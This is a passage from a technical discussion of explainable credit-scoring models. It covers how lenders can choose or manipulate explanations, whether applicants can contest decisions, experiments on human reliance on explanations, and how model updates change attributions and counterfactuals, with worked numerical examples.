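The discussion so far has assumed that whoever provides the explanation is honest. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that a provider can make a biased model's explanations look harmless. Many explanation methods rely on the model's scores for implausible mixtures of feature values, and the provider can manipulate those scores without changing anyone's decision.

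A lender may be able to produce an explanation that suits it without tampering with anything. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative settings, such as developers debugging their own model, from adversarial ones, in which the two sides want different things. A bank that refuses a loan knows that the applicant may use the explanation against it, so it has a reason to give one that is hard to contest. It can choose from many explanations because a complex model has no uniquely correct one, and the bank picks the explanation method, its settings, the reference data and, among equally accurate models, the model itself.

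Their experiments suggest that these choices give whoever produces the explanation a lot of freedom. On German credit data, a typical model had more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person. On breast cancer data, the SHAP explanations of a model with 96% accuracy were hard to tell apart from those of the same kind of model trained on random labels. Version 1's lender has similar freedom, because its choice of reference case alone could attribute the decision entirely to income.

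Bordt and colleagues conclude that outside checks don't solve the problem. An examiner has to query the model to check an explanation against it. But an examiner with that access can test the decisions directly, for example for discrimination, and doesn't need the explanation. Even with full access to the code and data, the examiner could not fault the lender's choice of explanation method, because several methods are defensible.

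This last step is less convincing than the rest. It concerns examiners, but the applicant has a legal right to an explanation and usually cannot query the model. Explanations may also save an examiner work. *XAudit* (2022) found in experiments that they considerably reduced the average number of queries an audit needed, although the worst-case results were much less encouraging. It left audits with incorrect explanations to future work, but a hostile lender is likely to give incorrect explanations.

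The best safeguard is to take away the lender's choices about how an explanation is produced. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does part of this for LIME. The lender publishes a commitment, a string of characters that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. With each decision, it sends a zero-knowledge proof that lets the applicant check that the lender ran LIME correctly on the committed model, while revealing nothing else about the weights. The lender and the applicant each contribute to the random seed, so the lender can't keep trying seeds until it gets a result it likes. For neural networks and standard LIME, creating a proof took at most 1.5 minutes and checking it took 0.12 seconds.

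The commitment prevents a lender from using one model for decisions and another for explanations, or from changing the settings for an awkward applicant. The lender can still choose a convenient model and settings before making the commitment. A regulator would have to set the method, the settings and the rule for choosing reference cases. Otherwise, as Bordt and colleagues argue, an explanation from the lender is poor evidence that the lender treated the applicant fairly.

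### What an outsider can check

An applicant who receives the attribution of −20, −70 and −120 can check that her data are right and that the shares add up to −210, but an invented list of −90, −70 and −50 would have the same total. Most of the tests above require access to the model.

| Access | Possible checks | Still open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One explanation and one's own data | Whether the data are correct, the shares add up and the lender names the reference case | Whether the shares came from the model |
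| Many people's decisions and explanations | Whether a broad anchor holds for other people, and whether anyone with the values in a counterfactual got the promised decision | Whether narrow explanations are true |
| Queries to the model | Slight changes, replacements, a fresh attribution by another method, direct tests for discrimination | Whether the model answering is the one that made the decision |
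| The recorded version, code, reference data and seeds | Reproducing the decision and the explanation, new seeds, other reference cases | Which of several defensible explanations the lender should have given |

Pooling looks attractive to consumer groups because it needs no cooperation from the lender, and it works for some explanations. The applicant's anchor, "debt above 40 and months below 12", covered 15% of the sampled cases and correctly predicted the decision in 96% of those. Among 1,000 decisions from the same population, about 150 would match the rule, and about 6 of those should be approvals. If 40 were approvals, the lender's claim of 96% accuracy would be false.

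In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) proved that the number of cases needed grows as the region covered by each explanation shrinks. Suppose an explanation applies only to people who meet 20 independent conditions, each met by half of all borrowers. It would cover about one borrower in a million, so even a very large pool might contain nobody to compare the applicant with. Their result applies to anchors, LIME and gradients but not to SHAP, which does not define a region in which its explanation should hold. They conclude that when a model has many features, groups of users cannot verify its explanations by pooling them, and that an auditor with more access to the model is needed.

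## Using an explanation to challenge a decision

An applicant who contests a refusal, instead of seeking recourse, needs evidence that the lender made a mistake. An attribution alone can't provide this, because the refusal may have been right regardless of how version 1 arrived at 450 points.

### Three decisions to compare

Freiesleben and colleagues write the actual decision and their two standards for judging it as follows:

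- The correct decision is to approve if *y* = 1, which means that the person would repay.
- The decision the evidence warrants is to approve if *p*(*x*) > τ. Here *x* stands for the person's true features, *p*(*x*) for the real probability that someone with those features repays, and τ for the lender's threshold.
- The actual decision is to approve if *p̂*(*x̃*) > τ, where *p̂* is the model's estimate and *x̃* stands for the features in the lender's file.

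Suppose a lender approves anyone whose probability of repayment is above 80%, and its model gives an applicant 70%. If 85% of people with her true features repay, the evidence warranted approval, and the refusal is "epistemically contestable". If only 75% repay, the refusal was warranted even if she would have repaid. The refusal is then only "normatively contestable", which is much harder to establish because nobody can observe whether she would have repaid a loan she never received.

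Both standards come from the lender, which wants borrowers who repay and chose the threshold. It therefore has a reason to reverse a refusal that does not meet them. An applicant who thinks the threshold is too strict, or the training data reflect past discrimination, needs an ethical argument instead.

### What a surprising explanation proves

A decision can look suspicious when its explanation conflicts with common sense. For example, LIME might show that asking for a larger loan would improve an applicant's chances. Freiesleben and colleagues prove three theorems about such conflicts. They argue that even if the common-sense rule is correct, the conflict shows only that the model is wrong somewhere near the applicant.

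The counterexamples all use one invented model with a single feature, *x*, between 0 and 1. The true probability of repayment equals *x* and the threshold is 0.5, so the lender should approve people above 0.5. The model instead estimates the probability as 2*x* below 0.5 and 2 − 2*x* from 0.5 upwards, so it approves everyone between 0.25 and 0.75. "Nearby" means within 0.1.

| Explanation | Common-sense rule | Person | Actual decision | Warranted decision | Error nearby |
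| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Counterfactual | Very similar people should get the same decision | 0.2 | Refuse | Refuse | The model approves 0.26 |
| LIME | A higher *x* should not lower the probability | 0.6 | Approve | Approve | The model estimates 0.9 at 0.55 |
| Anchor | An *x* below 0.5 is enough reason to refuse | 0.55 | Approve | Approve | The model approves 0.49 |

The person at 0.2 learns that the model would have approved someone at 0.26. (The paper uses 0.25, but the model still refuses there because its estimate is exactly 0.5.) If two such similar people should get the same decision, the model must be wrong about one of them. Here the model is wrong to approve the person at 0.26, so the mistake doesn't help the person at 0.2.

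The rule about similar people is also easy to misapply. Any threshold will separate some people who are almost alike. Version 1, for example, refuses someone who scores 558 and approves someone who scores 560. If the rule applied to every such pair, everyone would have to get the same decision.

The theorem about LIME also requires the line's mean squared error to be smaller than the variance that the feature alone produces in the line's predictions. Otherwise, the line may slope the wrong way because it fits the model badly. If the line meets this condition and still slopes the wrong way, the model's estimates must be wrong somewhere nearby, although its decisions may all be right. Between 0.5 and 0.7, for example, the invented model gets almost every probability wrong, but its estimates stay above 0.5, so it correctly approves everyone.

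Freiesleben and colleagues trained a decision tree on German credit data. It refused an applicant who asked for 1,344 Deutschmarks but would have approved a request for 1,382. That is a good reason to distrust the tree. It was also right in only 68% of test cases, while approving everyone would have been right in 70%. But the applicant may have been a poor risk at either amount, so the inconsistency doesn't show that the refusal was wrong.

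The argument about anchors is weaker. The theorem concerns a person who meets a common-sense rule while an anchor points to the opposite decision. It proves that there is an error nearby if sampled cases that meet both the rule and the anchor are more common than the anchor's exceptions. But the person in the counterexample, at 0.55, does not meet the rule, which covers only values below 0.5. If a person does meet a correct rule that is sufficient for approval, the rule and the refusal are enough to prove that the refusal is wrong, without an anchor. The hard part is showing that the rule is correct, and the lender's own written policy would be the best source for such a rule.

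A decision can also be wrong when nothing in its explanation conflicts with what people expect. Version 1 treats every feature as anyone would expect, so explanations of its refusals look sensible even when the payment date on file is wrong.

### Evidence about the case itself

Freiesleben and colleagues think three kinds of evidence can justify reversing a decision: wrong data, relevant facts the model ignored, and disagreement among equally good models.

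Wrong data is the most straightforward ground for a challenge. If the applicant proves that a recorded value is false, and the model would have approved her with the true one, the refusal was unwarranted. This assumes that the model makes the warranted decision when it has the right data, but a lender that relies on the model for everyone else can hardly deny that. Not every error changes the decision. If the applicant's last missed payment was 13 months ago, rather than 6 as recorded, she would score 545 and version 1 would still refuse her. She would have to prove that it was at least 16 months ago. To find this out, she needs to see her file and run the model on corrected values, which the paper calls "what-if" access.

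An ignored fact is one that would have changed the warranted decision if the lender had considered it. Suppose the applicant missed her payment because her bank's computers failed, and she paid the next day. Version 1 has no feature for this, and the lender probably has no data on how such failures affect repayment, so the applicant has to persuade a person that the fact matters.

The paper supports the use of such evidence with a theorem that considering more evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions, provided predictions are as good as the available evidence allows. This is true for a threshold of 0.5, but not for every threshold. Suppose 82 of 100 applicants would repay and the threshold is 0.8. With no other information, the lender approves them all and makes 18 mistakes. New evidence then splits the applicants into two groups of 50, with repayment rates of 94% and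 70%. The lender now refuses the second group and makes 38 mistakes, approving 3 people who would not repay and refusing 35 who would.

The number of mistakes has risen from 18 to 38, but if a default costs four times as much as a lost customer, their total cost has fallen from 72 to 47. The lender still has a good reason to consider new evidence, but considering it does not guarantee fewer wrong decisions. The lender also has to allow for applicants mostly submitting evidence that helps them.

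Disagreement among models is harder to interpret. Suppose the lender repeats its training process with different random seeds and other defensible choices, and gets ten models. Seven refuse the applicant and three approve her. If the evidence warrants a refusal, three of the ten models are wrong about her. If it warrants an approval, seven are wrong. At least 30% are wrong in either case. The general result, which assumes that her data are correct, is:

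chance of a wrong decision ≥ min(share of models that approve, share of models that refuse)

Ten models give only a rough estimate. Three approvals out of ten are compatible with a true approval rate from about 7% to 65%. Small samples also tend to make the estimated bound too low. If the training process produced approving and refusing models equally often, the true bound would be 50%, but the average estimate from ten models would be 38%. If the models all agree, the estimated bound is zero, but they could still all be wrong, because models trained on the same data can make the same mistake.

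The 30% figure is a bound on the chance that a model picked at random from the process would be wrong about the applicant. It doesn't give the chance that this refusal was wrong, because the lender has already picked a model, and that model refused her. If the evidence warrants a refusal, the lender's model is one of the seven that are right, even though the bound is still 30%. To estimate the chance that the refusal was wrong, the lender would need to know how often the evidence warrants an approval when models split seven to three, which can't be worked out from the votes alone.

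Freiesleben and colleagues therefore go too far when they list this disagreement among the evidence that warrants a reversal. A lender that reversed every refusal with a split like this would in effect loosen its approval standard. But the split is a good reason to review the case, because the outcome may have depended on an arbitrary choice made during training. Freiesleben and colleagues add that the lender should draw the comparison models at random and without regard to the applicant's features. Otherwise, either side could search for models that support its position.

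They also argue that European law may already entitle people to these kinds of evidence. Article 22(3) of the GDPR gives people subject to certain fully automated decisions the right to obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. In their view, these rights mean little if people can't obtain the evidence they need. This is a broad reading, as Article 22(3) does not mention what-if queries or comparisons between models.

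### Letting people query the model

In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, the philosophers Alice Huang and Thomas Grote distinguish evidence that is enough to trigger a review from evidence that is enough to overturn a decision. They use the lower standard, which a seven-to-three split could reasonably meet, and consider how well counterfactuals meet it for three kinds of failure.

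The right counterfactual can be powerful evidence of discrimination. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for low-skilled service jobs with employers whose software used the results of a personality test. To build a case, he needed to know whether a better test result would have got him an interview. More work experience might also have got him one, but knowing that would not have helped him show discrimination.

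One counterfactual may not be enough to reveal discrimination, because a model can discriminate through a combination of features. It might reject a Black woman and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept her if both were. With three such yes-or-no features, there are seven combinations of changes to check, and with ten there are 1,023.

A model can also be accurate in general but not for a particular person. In a hypothetical example, a model predicts that a patient, Yaojun, has a high risk of chronic fatigue because he is vegan. Vegan diets often contain less iron, but Yaojun has thalassaemia, which tends to cause an excess of it. He can use the explanation "If you were not vegan, your predicted risk would be lower" to challenge the prediction only if he knows enough medicine to see why the pattern doesn't apply to him.

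Counterfactuals expose errors in the data only by chance. If a bank has the wrong debt-to-income ratio for a mortgage applicant, she can discover the error from a counterfactual only if it includes that ratio and gives a limit that her actual ratio already meets. Showing her the file is easier and more reliable.

Huang and Grote propose letting people choose which changes to test, in a limited number of queries. This would stop a lender from sending only harmless counterfactuals, and people could use what they know about their own circumstances. The limit is meant to protect private data and trade secrets, but even a few queries would reveal much of version 1's formula if they returned scores. If the lender answered only "approved" or "refused", the applicant could still check whether correcting the payment date would have changed the decision.

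Some faults would remain hard to find. If race is not an input, nobody can test the effect of changing it, even though the model may treat postcodes differently in a way that closely follows race. People may also not know what to ask. Huang and Grote therefore suggest giving them access to case workers who know the law, the subject and previous cases. They accept that this would be expensive and do not settle how much cost is reasonable.

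### Justification or explanation?

In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, Górski (2026) argues that consumers need a legal justification more than a technical explanation. He borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between how someone reaches a conclusion and how they defend it. People expect a judge to give reasons based on the facts and the law, not to disclose which neurons fired during the case. A judge who relies on an expert witness can't simply say that the expert decided, and Górski thinks a bank that relies on a credit score should meet a similar standard.

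A justification of this kind sets out the facts and the relevant legal and contractual provisions, and argues from them to the decision. It also explains why the lender considers each type of data relevant. The lender in the invented example might write that the applicant's debt is half her income, that she missed a payment six months ago, and that its policy treats this combination as high risk because such borrowers have defaulted more often. She could dispute the date, the policy or the claim about past borrowers. An attribution of −120 points to the "months" feature gives her much less to dispute. Górski also cites research in which lawyers struggled to understand LIME and SHAP output.

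The best argument for technical explanation is that a convincing justification may have nothing to do with how the decision was made. A judge who writes reasons is also responsible for the ruling, but an employee who writes a letter defending a model's refusal may have had no part in the decision. The letter could cite a missed payment when the model relied mainly on something else. The Court of Justice's ruling in the Dun & Bradstreet case requires an account of the principles "actually applied", and only evidence about the model can show what those were.

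Górski accepts that technical methods can supply material for a justification, and suggests that language models could help write it. In research on credit models, *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026) supports using language models together with technical methods. It found that language models almost always kept the right top features when given a reference ranking, and concluded that they are better suited to putting auditable attributions into words than to replacing those attributions.

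A technical explanation is not enough by itself either. In *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) post-hoc explainability methods*, Vale, El-Sharif and Ali (2022) conclude that such explanations are often useful but cannot be the only safeguard of fairness under EU non-discrimination law. A lender should therefore give reasons that the applicant can dispute, and keep the technical evidence a reviewer needs to check whether the model's decision was based on those reasons.

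### Do explanations help reviewers catch mistakes?

A successful challenge usually requires a person to overrule the model. Several recent experiments suggest that explanations make people more likely to follow an AI system without helping them notice when it is wrong.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with advice from an AI system that was right 75% of the time. Written explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. But people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.52). These figures imply that overall accuracy rose from about 62% to 65%, still below the 75% people would have reached by always following the AI.

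The researchers also showed some participants two separate assessments, one based on photographs of the car and the other on its specifications. When the two agreed, people overrode wrong advice 25.0% of the time, compared with 37.5% when they saw just the combined advice. The researchers had chosen cases in which the AI was right equally often whether or not the assessments agreed, so agreement was no sign of accuracy. A reviewer might likewise fail to overturn a wrong refusal because two explanation methods gave the same reasons for it.

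Fluent explanations may be especially risky. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that explanations written by language models made people rely on the AI more, mostly when it was wrong, but did not change people's overall accuracy. The analysis was exploratory, so the findings need confirmation.

Explanations that point to outside evidence may be safer. In a fact-checking experiment, *Show me the evidence* (2026) found that explanations based on extracts from the evidence did not increase people's reliance on wrong advice, compared with no explanation. This doesn't mean that people caught more errors.

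Explanations can also change decisions even when they contain no information about the case. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, had 48 non-experts make parole decisions alone, with AI recommendations, and with recommendations plus a display of the AI's supposed ethnic bias. People made fairer decisions with the display than alone, but the display did not significantly reduce their tendency to defer to the AI. The display showed randomly generated bias figures, so it may have worked mainly as a reminder to be fair.

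Some evidence favours explanations. Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, deliberately weakened a model that predicted bicycle rentals and gave 42 people plots of how each feature affected its predictions. The participants' own predictions were off by 99 rentals on average, compared with 121 for the model. They identified the model's weak areas 33% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. However, they had practised with feedback and knew from everyday life that strong winds shouldn't increase cycling. The study also had no group without plots, so it can't show how much the explanations contributed. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed an earlier experiment on spotting deceptive texts and found that all three types of explanation reliably improved people's decisions.

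Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to combine results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People working with AI did better than people alone by about half a standard deviation, and the gain was larger when the AI gave explanations. But they still did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The finding about explanations was exploratory and may reflect other differences between the studies. It is also about overall performance, which can improve even if people catch no more errors, as it did with the used cars.

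"Evaluative AI" gives reviewers evidence for and against the possible answers and leaves them to weigh it. This may work better than giving them a recommendation with an explanation. In an experiment on reporting illegal online content, *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) found that wrong AI assistance reduced accuracy less with evaluative AI than with conventional explanations. When the AI was right, people decided faster with conventional explanations.

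These experiments mostly tested people making a first decision, whereas a reviewer handling an appeal would also have the applicant's objections and any new documents. Mishra and colleagues suggest that their explanations failed to expose errors because the explanations described the AI's reasoning and added no evidence about the car. A bank statement showing when the applicant really missed her last payment would give a reviewer that kind of evidence.

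## Explaining a decision after the model has been updated

A challenge can take months, and by the time a reviewer sees the bank statement the lender may have replaced version 1.

### What an update can alter

An update can range from running the same training program again to switching to a new type of model. It can change one or more of six things.

| What changes | Example | How it reaches an explanation |
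| --- | --- | --- |
| Training data | The lender adds last year's loans | The model learns new weights, so scores and shares both move |
| Random seed | The lender trains again on the same data | A complex model may settle on a different, equally accurate formula |
| Architecture | Decision trees replace a linear formula | The model gains or loses the ability to represent interactions |
| Features and data processing | The lender starts counting missed phone bills | A feature gains or loses a share, or the same person gets a different value |
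| Threshold | The lender raises its cut-off | Scores and their attributions stay the same, but counterfactuals that landed on the old cut-off fail |
| Reference cases | The lender draws a new sample of approved borrowers | Shares move although the model has not changed |

The reference cases are easy to overlook because they can change without anyone deciding to change them. Sudjianto and Burakov compare a refused applicant with people whose estimated risk is at or just below the lender's limit. A new model rescores everybody, which changes who is in that group. If the lender then recalculates the applicant's attribution, both the formula and the comparison group are different. To find out which one changed the shares, the lender has to repeat the calculation with the new formula and the old group.

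### Two questions that need different versions

An applicant who asks why they were refused is asking about the version of the model that made the decision and the data it used that day. Whether they would be refused now is a separate question, which depends on the current version and their current circumstances.

The law on reasons for refusal concerns the past decision. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out that the commentary on Regulation B limits the stated reasons to factors the lender actually scored and forbids the lender to omit any factor that was a principal reason. The paper connects this to the original purpose of refusal notices, which was to discourage discrimination. A lender that could choose its reasons freely might give a harmless one in place of a protected characteristic. Explaining an old refusal with a new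 model can unintentionally have the same effect.

The lender therefore needs to archive version 1, and it should keep the trained model itself because instructions for retraining it may not be enough. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, warn that one generic seed may not reproduce a neural network. They recommend separate records for the random starting weights, the order of the training data and any random steps during training, along with the software and hardware. Even then, results can vary somewhat between machines.

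The archive should also hold the data-processing code, the reference cases and the settings of the explanation method, so the lender can reproduce the applicant's attribution as well as her score.

### Two new versions of the lending model

Suppose the lender retrains on newer loans and gets version 2:

score = 500 + 2.5 × income − 2.5 × debt + 4 × months, minus a further 40 if debt is above 35 and months are below 12

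Version 3 is a different replacement, a purely linear formula with no penalty:

score = 380 + 5 × income − 2 × debt + 2 × months

The threshold stays at 560, and both versions would refuse the applicant on her original data.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Applicant's score | 450 | 459 | 492 |
| P's score | 660 | 646 | 618 |
| Income's share of the gap | −20 | −25 | −50 |
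| Debt's share | −70 | −70 | −40 |
| Months' share | −120 | −92 | −36 |
| Total gap | −210 | −187 | −126 |

The explanation for version 2 lists the same reasons in the same order, and debt's share is unchanged, even though version 2 uses debt differently. Each percentage point now lowers the score by 2.5 points instead of 2, which adds 10 points to debt's share. The penalty has shrunk from 60 points to 40, which takes 10 points off debt's half of it. The two changes cancel out, so an unchanged share does not show that the model still uses the feature in the same way.

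Version 3 reverses the order of the reasons. A US lender giving two principal reasons would name months and debt under version 1, but income and debt under version 3. If the lender no longer had version 1 and explained the old refusal using version 3, it would tell the applicant that income was the main problem, even though income had the smallest share under version 1.

The four counterfactuals from version 1 fare differently again.

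| Change promised under version 1 | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Months 16 | 560 | 539 | 512 |
| Debt 25 | 560 | 561.5 | 542 |
| Income 95 | 560 | 596.5 | 767 |
| Debt 40 and months 12 | 560 | 548 | 524 |

The combined change in debt and months no longer works under version 2. That update left her reasons almost unchanged, so a lender that compared only the attributions would not have noticed.

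The anchor "debt above 40 and months below 12" still holds under version 2, which would refuse 96% of the matching borrowers in the earlier sample. That sample contains nobody with debt between 30 and 50, so it also cannot show that the penalty now starts at 35. Under version 3, the anchor's precision falls to 50%, because an income of 60 outweighs the other two problems. A better anchor for version 3 is "income at most 40 and months below 12", which is right for every matching case in the sample. Under version 1, that rule's precision was only 60%.

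When the applicant asks what would happen now, her own circumstances may have changed as well. Suppose six months have passed without another missed payment, and her income and debt are the same. She scores 523 under version 2, which is 73 points more than when she was refused. How much of that is due to the update depends on the order in which the lender makes the comparison:

- On her old data, the update adds 9 points (450 to 459), and the six months then add 64.
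- On her new data, the six months add 90 points (450 to 540), and the update then takes away 17.

The update would have helped her slightly on the day of the refusal, but it hurts her today. She cannot see this if the lender reports only 450 and 523, so the lender should give her all four scores.

### Counterfactuals after retraining

Version 2 has visibly different weights, but a counterfactual can fail after a much smaller change. Early evidence comes from *Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models*, in which Black, Fredrikson and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network on each of six datasets and used several established methods to find counterfactuals for it. Keeping everything else the same, they then trained 100 more networks with different random seeds, and another 100 with the original seed but one training record removed.

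They measured the invalidation rate, the proportion of counterfactuals that a retrained network classified differently from the original. The table shows the range of rates across the methods for the three credit datasets and for the dataset with the worst result.

| Dataset | One record removed | New seed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| German credit | 20–41% | 35–61% |
| Home equity credit lines (US) | 4–55% | 11–61% |
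| Credit card default (Taiwan) | 2–30% | 20–78% |
| Seizure detection | 16–94% | 11–94% |

The often-quoted figure of 94% comes from the seizure data, so it is not an estimate for lending. In the credit data, though, most of the advice that some methods gave for one network would still have failed under another that differed only in its random seed.

Adding a margin to each counterfactual helps keep it valid after an update if the model is linear, because a linear model has only one boundary. A neural network's boundary can bend, and Black and colleagues proved that moving away from one part of it can bring a person closer to another part. In their data, the size of the change in the counterfactual explained at most 17% of the variation in invalidation rates, and usually about 5% or less. Counterfactuals that resembled real cases were often more likely to stay valid, and some methods now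 search for counterfactuals that will survive updates.

These rates show that a lender cannot assume its old advice still holds just because the new model has the same design and almost the same data. They apply only to neural networks and don't describe a typical update, which usually adds many new records and may also change the features.

*ReasonX* (2026) shows a similar effect in much simpler models. It splits a census dataset in half, trains a decision tree at most three levels deep on each half, and explains both trees' predictions for the same person. Some of the rules describing what would change the first tree's prediction do not fully hold for the second. This is a single example, and the paper does not estimate how often the effect occurs.

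### Reasons after retraining

Retraining a model can also leave a decision unchanged but change the reasons for it. Apicella and colleagues tested this by training sets of 100 neural networks, varying one source of randomness at a time. Among networks with similar accuracy, they compared pairs that gave the same answer for the same case and counted how many of their most important features matched. On the three tabular datasets, new starting weights generally reduced the overlap most. Changing the order of the training data, or which units were randomly switched off during training, usually reduced it less. The datasets covered spoken letters, handwritten digits and waveforms, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to credit.

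In *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, Lin and Wang (2025) trained 100 boosted-tree models on 30,000 Taiwanese credit card accounts, changing only the random seed. The models were almost equally good at ranking defaulters above other customers. Lin and Wang then ranked each model's features by their total SHAP values across all accounts. The strongest and weakest features kept similar ranks from one model to the next, but the ranks of those in the middle varied.

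That is reassuring about the model's most influential features but less so about individual notices, because a feature in the middle of the overall ranking can be the principal reason for one person's refusal. Lin and Wang treat unstable explanations as a compliance risk, but US law requires each notice to match the model that made the decision and does not require the reasons to be the same under two different models.

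Changing the type of model has a larger effect. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* compared four tree-based models and a logistic regression on 24 datasets, using only cases in which all five made the same prediction. For each case, it measured how similarly pairs of models ranked the features, using a correlation that runs from −1 (reverse order) to 1 (same order). The average was 0.676 for two tree-based models and 0.415 for a tree-based model and the regression. Of the 93,510 comparisons, 35.4% had a correlation below 0.5.

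At least one of the top three features, the ones people would see in an explanation, differed in 76.8% of pairs. For defendants whom both models rated as high-risk, the main reason was previous convictions with boosted trees and age with logistic regression.

The paper's claim that retraining explains none of this is too strong. Its evidence is that boosted trees trained on the same data with different seeds gave identical rankings, with a correlation of 1.000. But the program it used does no random sampling by default, so changing the seed probably produced identical models. Neural networks do depend on the seed, and the paper's results for them are much less stable. Pairs of networks had an average correlation of 0.552, and 34.4% of pairs fell below 0.5.

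The paper also proposes a reliability score for each case, the average correlation between the rankings of several models that agree on the decision. When the score from four models was above 0.7, a fifth model agreed with them 89.2% of the time, compared with 34.1% when the score was below 0.5. A lender could use the score to predict whose reasons the next update is likely to change. The paper suggests withholding explanations with low scores and sending those cases to a person. That review may be worthwhile, but the lender still has to state its reasons.

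*Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling* (2023) warns that regular retraining can make explanations more inconsistent, and recommends combining several models. In its experiments, the explanations of such combinations agreed with each other more than those of single models. This is a reasonable remedy if the combination also makes the decisions. If a lender decides with one model but averages the explanations of ten, the result may not describe the model that refused the applicant.

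### Stable explanations that become less accurate

Even without an update, the mix of applicants changes over time. Several researchers track attributions to detect this. *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025), for example, retrains credit models every year and measures how similar each year's average SHAP values are to the previous year's. High similarity is easy to misread as proof that the explanations are still good.

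In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, Ozechi (2026) tested that assumption on payment card fraud. Ozechi trained an isolation forest, which flags transactions that a few random splits can separate from the rest, and applied it unchanged to four later periods. Most of the inputs had shifted by then, but Ozechi found no sign that the relationship between the inputs and fraud had changed. The ranking of features stayed much the same, with correlations of 0.81 to 0.83 between one period and the next.

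To measure fidelity, Ozechi replaced the five features that each explanation ranked highest with typical values and recorded how much the score changed. The average change was 3.49% in the first period and 3.17% in the last, a relative fall of 9.1%. A ranking shows only the order of the features, so it can stay the same while the top features lose influence over the score.

The fall may overstate the problem. Over time, the explanations gave the top five features slightly less of the total weight, down from 18% to 17%. Replacing less important features should change the score less, so part of the fall could reflect accurate explanations of a score spread over more inputs.

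The study's comparison between models is more relevant to an update. Ozechi retrained the detector on all the data up to each period and tested the original model's explanations on the retrained one. Replacing the features listed in those explanations moved the retrained model's score only 72% to 77% as much as replacing the features in its own explanations, and this gap did not widen over the four periods. The effect was still about 14 to 16 times that of replacing five features at random. These averages come from one dataset and one type of detector, and they don't rule out a complete reversal for one person, as happens to the applicant under version 3.

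Ozechi recommends generating new explanations after every model update. This is right for decisions the new model makes, but a new explanation of the applicant's old refusal would replace an accurate explanation with an account of a decision that version 1 never made.

Attributions can also stay stable while a model becomes less fair. Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*, added artificial noise to age and race in data on criminal defendants, without changing the model that predicted reoffending. Among defendants in the protected group who did not reoffend, the proportion the model wrongly flagged rose from 37.84% to 70.39%. In the other group, it rose from 10.17% to 36.17%. SHAP attributions stayed largely the same. They describe how a model uses its inputs, not whether its predictions are correct. The noise was severe, so these figures don't indicate how much a lender's error rates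 would change.

### Subtracting one attribution from another

The most direct way to see how an update changed the reasons is to explain the same case under both versions and subtract. Hemmat and Fatemi (2025), in *Delta-Audit*, define the difference for each feature as:

change in share = share under the new version − share under the old version

Both attributions must use the same reference case and explain the same outcome. From version 1 to version 2, the applicant's shares change by −5 for income, 0 for debt and +28 for months. From version 1 to version 3, they change by −30, +30 and +84.

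Hemmat and Fatemi tried this on 45 pairs of models, covering five types of model and three small datasets on breast cancer, wine and handwritten digits. To get each share, they replaced one feature with a typical value and measured how much the output changed. Cosmetic updates, such as a different way of searching for the same neighbouring cases, left the shares unchanged. Changing the depth of a random forest's trees changed the shares a lot, and the cases with the largest changes in shares also tended to have the largest changes in output.

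They suggest treating an update as risky if the shares change substantially without following the changes in output. They also recommend investigating if the Jensen–Shannon divergence is above 0.15. The divergence measures how differently two attributions spread their total over the features, and it is 0 when the proportions are identical. For the applicant, version 3 reverses the order of all three reasons, yet the divergence from version 1 is only about 0.11 (0.07 with natural logarithms). They say their cut-offs are not universal and suit models with 13 to 64 features, so a lender has to set its own by looking at cases where the stated reasons would change.

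Another of Hemmat and Fatemi's checks tests whether the changes in the shares add up to the change in the person's score, and it can raise a false alarm. From version 1 to version 2, the changes in the applicant's shares add up to 23, but her score rises by only 9. The other 14 points come from P, whose score falls from 660 to 646. Neither attribution is wrong, because Shapley shares divide the gap between the two people's scores, and both scores have changed. Hemmat and Fatemi suggest trying integrated gradients when the totals don't match, but its shares also add up to a gap, so the mismatch would remain. The lender should instead compare the total with the change in the gap, which is 23.

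### A procedure before release

A lender can find most of these problems before a new version makes any decisions. It needs both versions, a set of past applications and the explanations it has already sent.

1. **Freeze a set of test cases.** Include refusals near the threshold, decisions that people have challenged, and applicants who have received advice. *Alteron* (2026), a tool for testing updates to text classifiers, stores its test set with a hash, a digital fingerprint that exposes later changes, and uses the same set for every version.
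2. **Compare the decisions.** List everyone whose result changes, even if overall accuracy improves. Across 81 comparisons, *Alteron* flagged 16 cases of worse behaviour, 11 of them serious enough to block a release. Some of the new versions were better overall.
3. **Compare the attributions with the old reference cases.** Use the same method and settings for both versions. Then repeat the comparison with the new reference cases to see how much they add.
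4. **Measure the change in ranking for each person.** Dhayalkar (2026), in *Reasoning Stabilization Point*, uses 1 minus the rank correlation to follow a language model's attributions during training. Applied to the sizes of the applicant's shares, it gives 0 for version 2, where the order is the same, and the maximum of 2 for version 3. Check the highest values individually, since an average can hide them.
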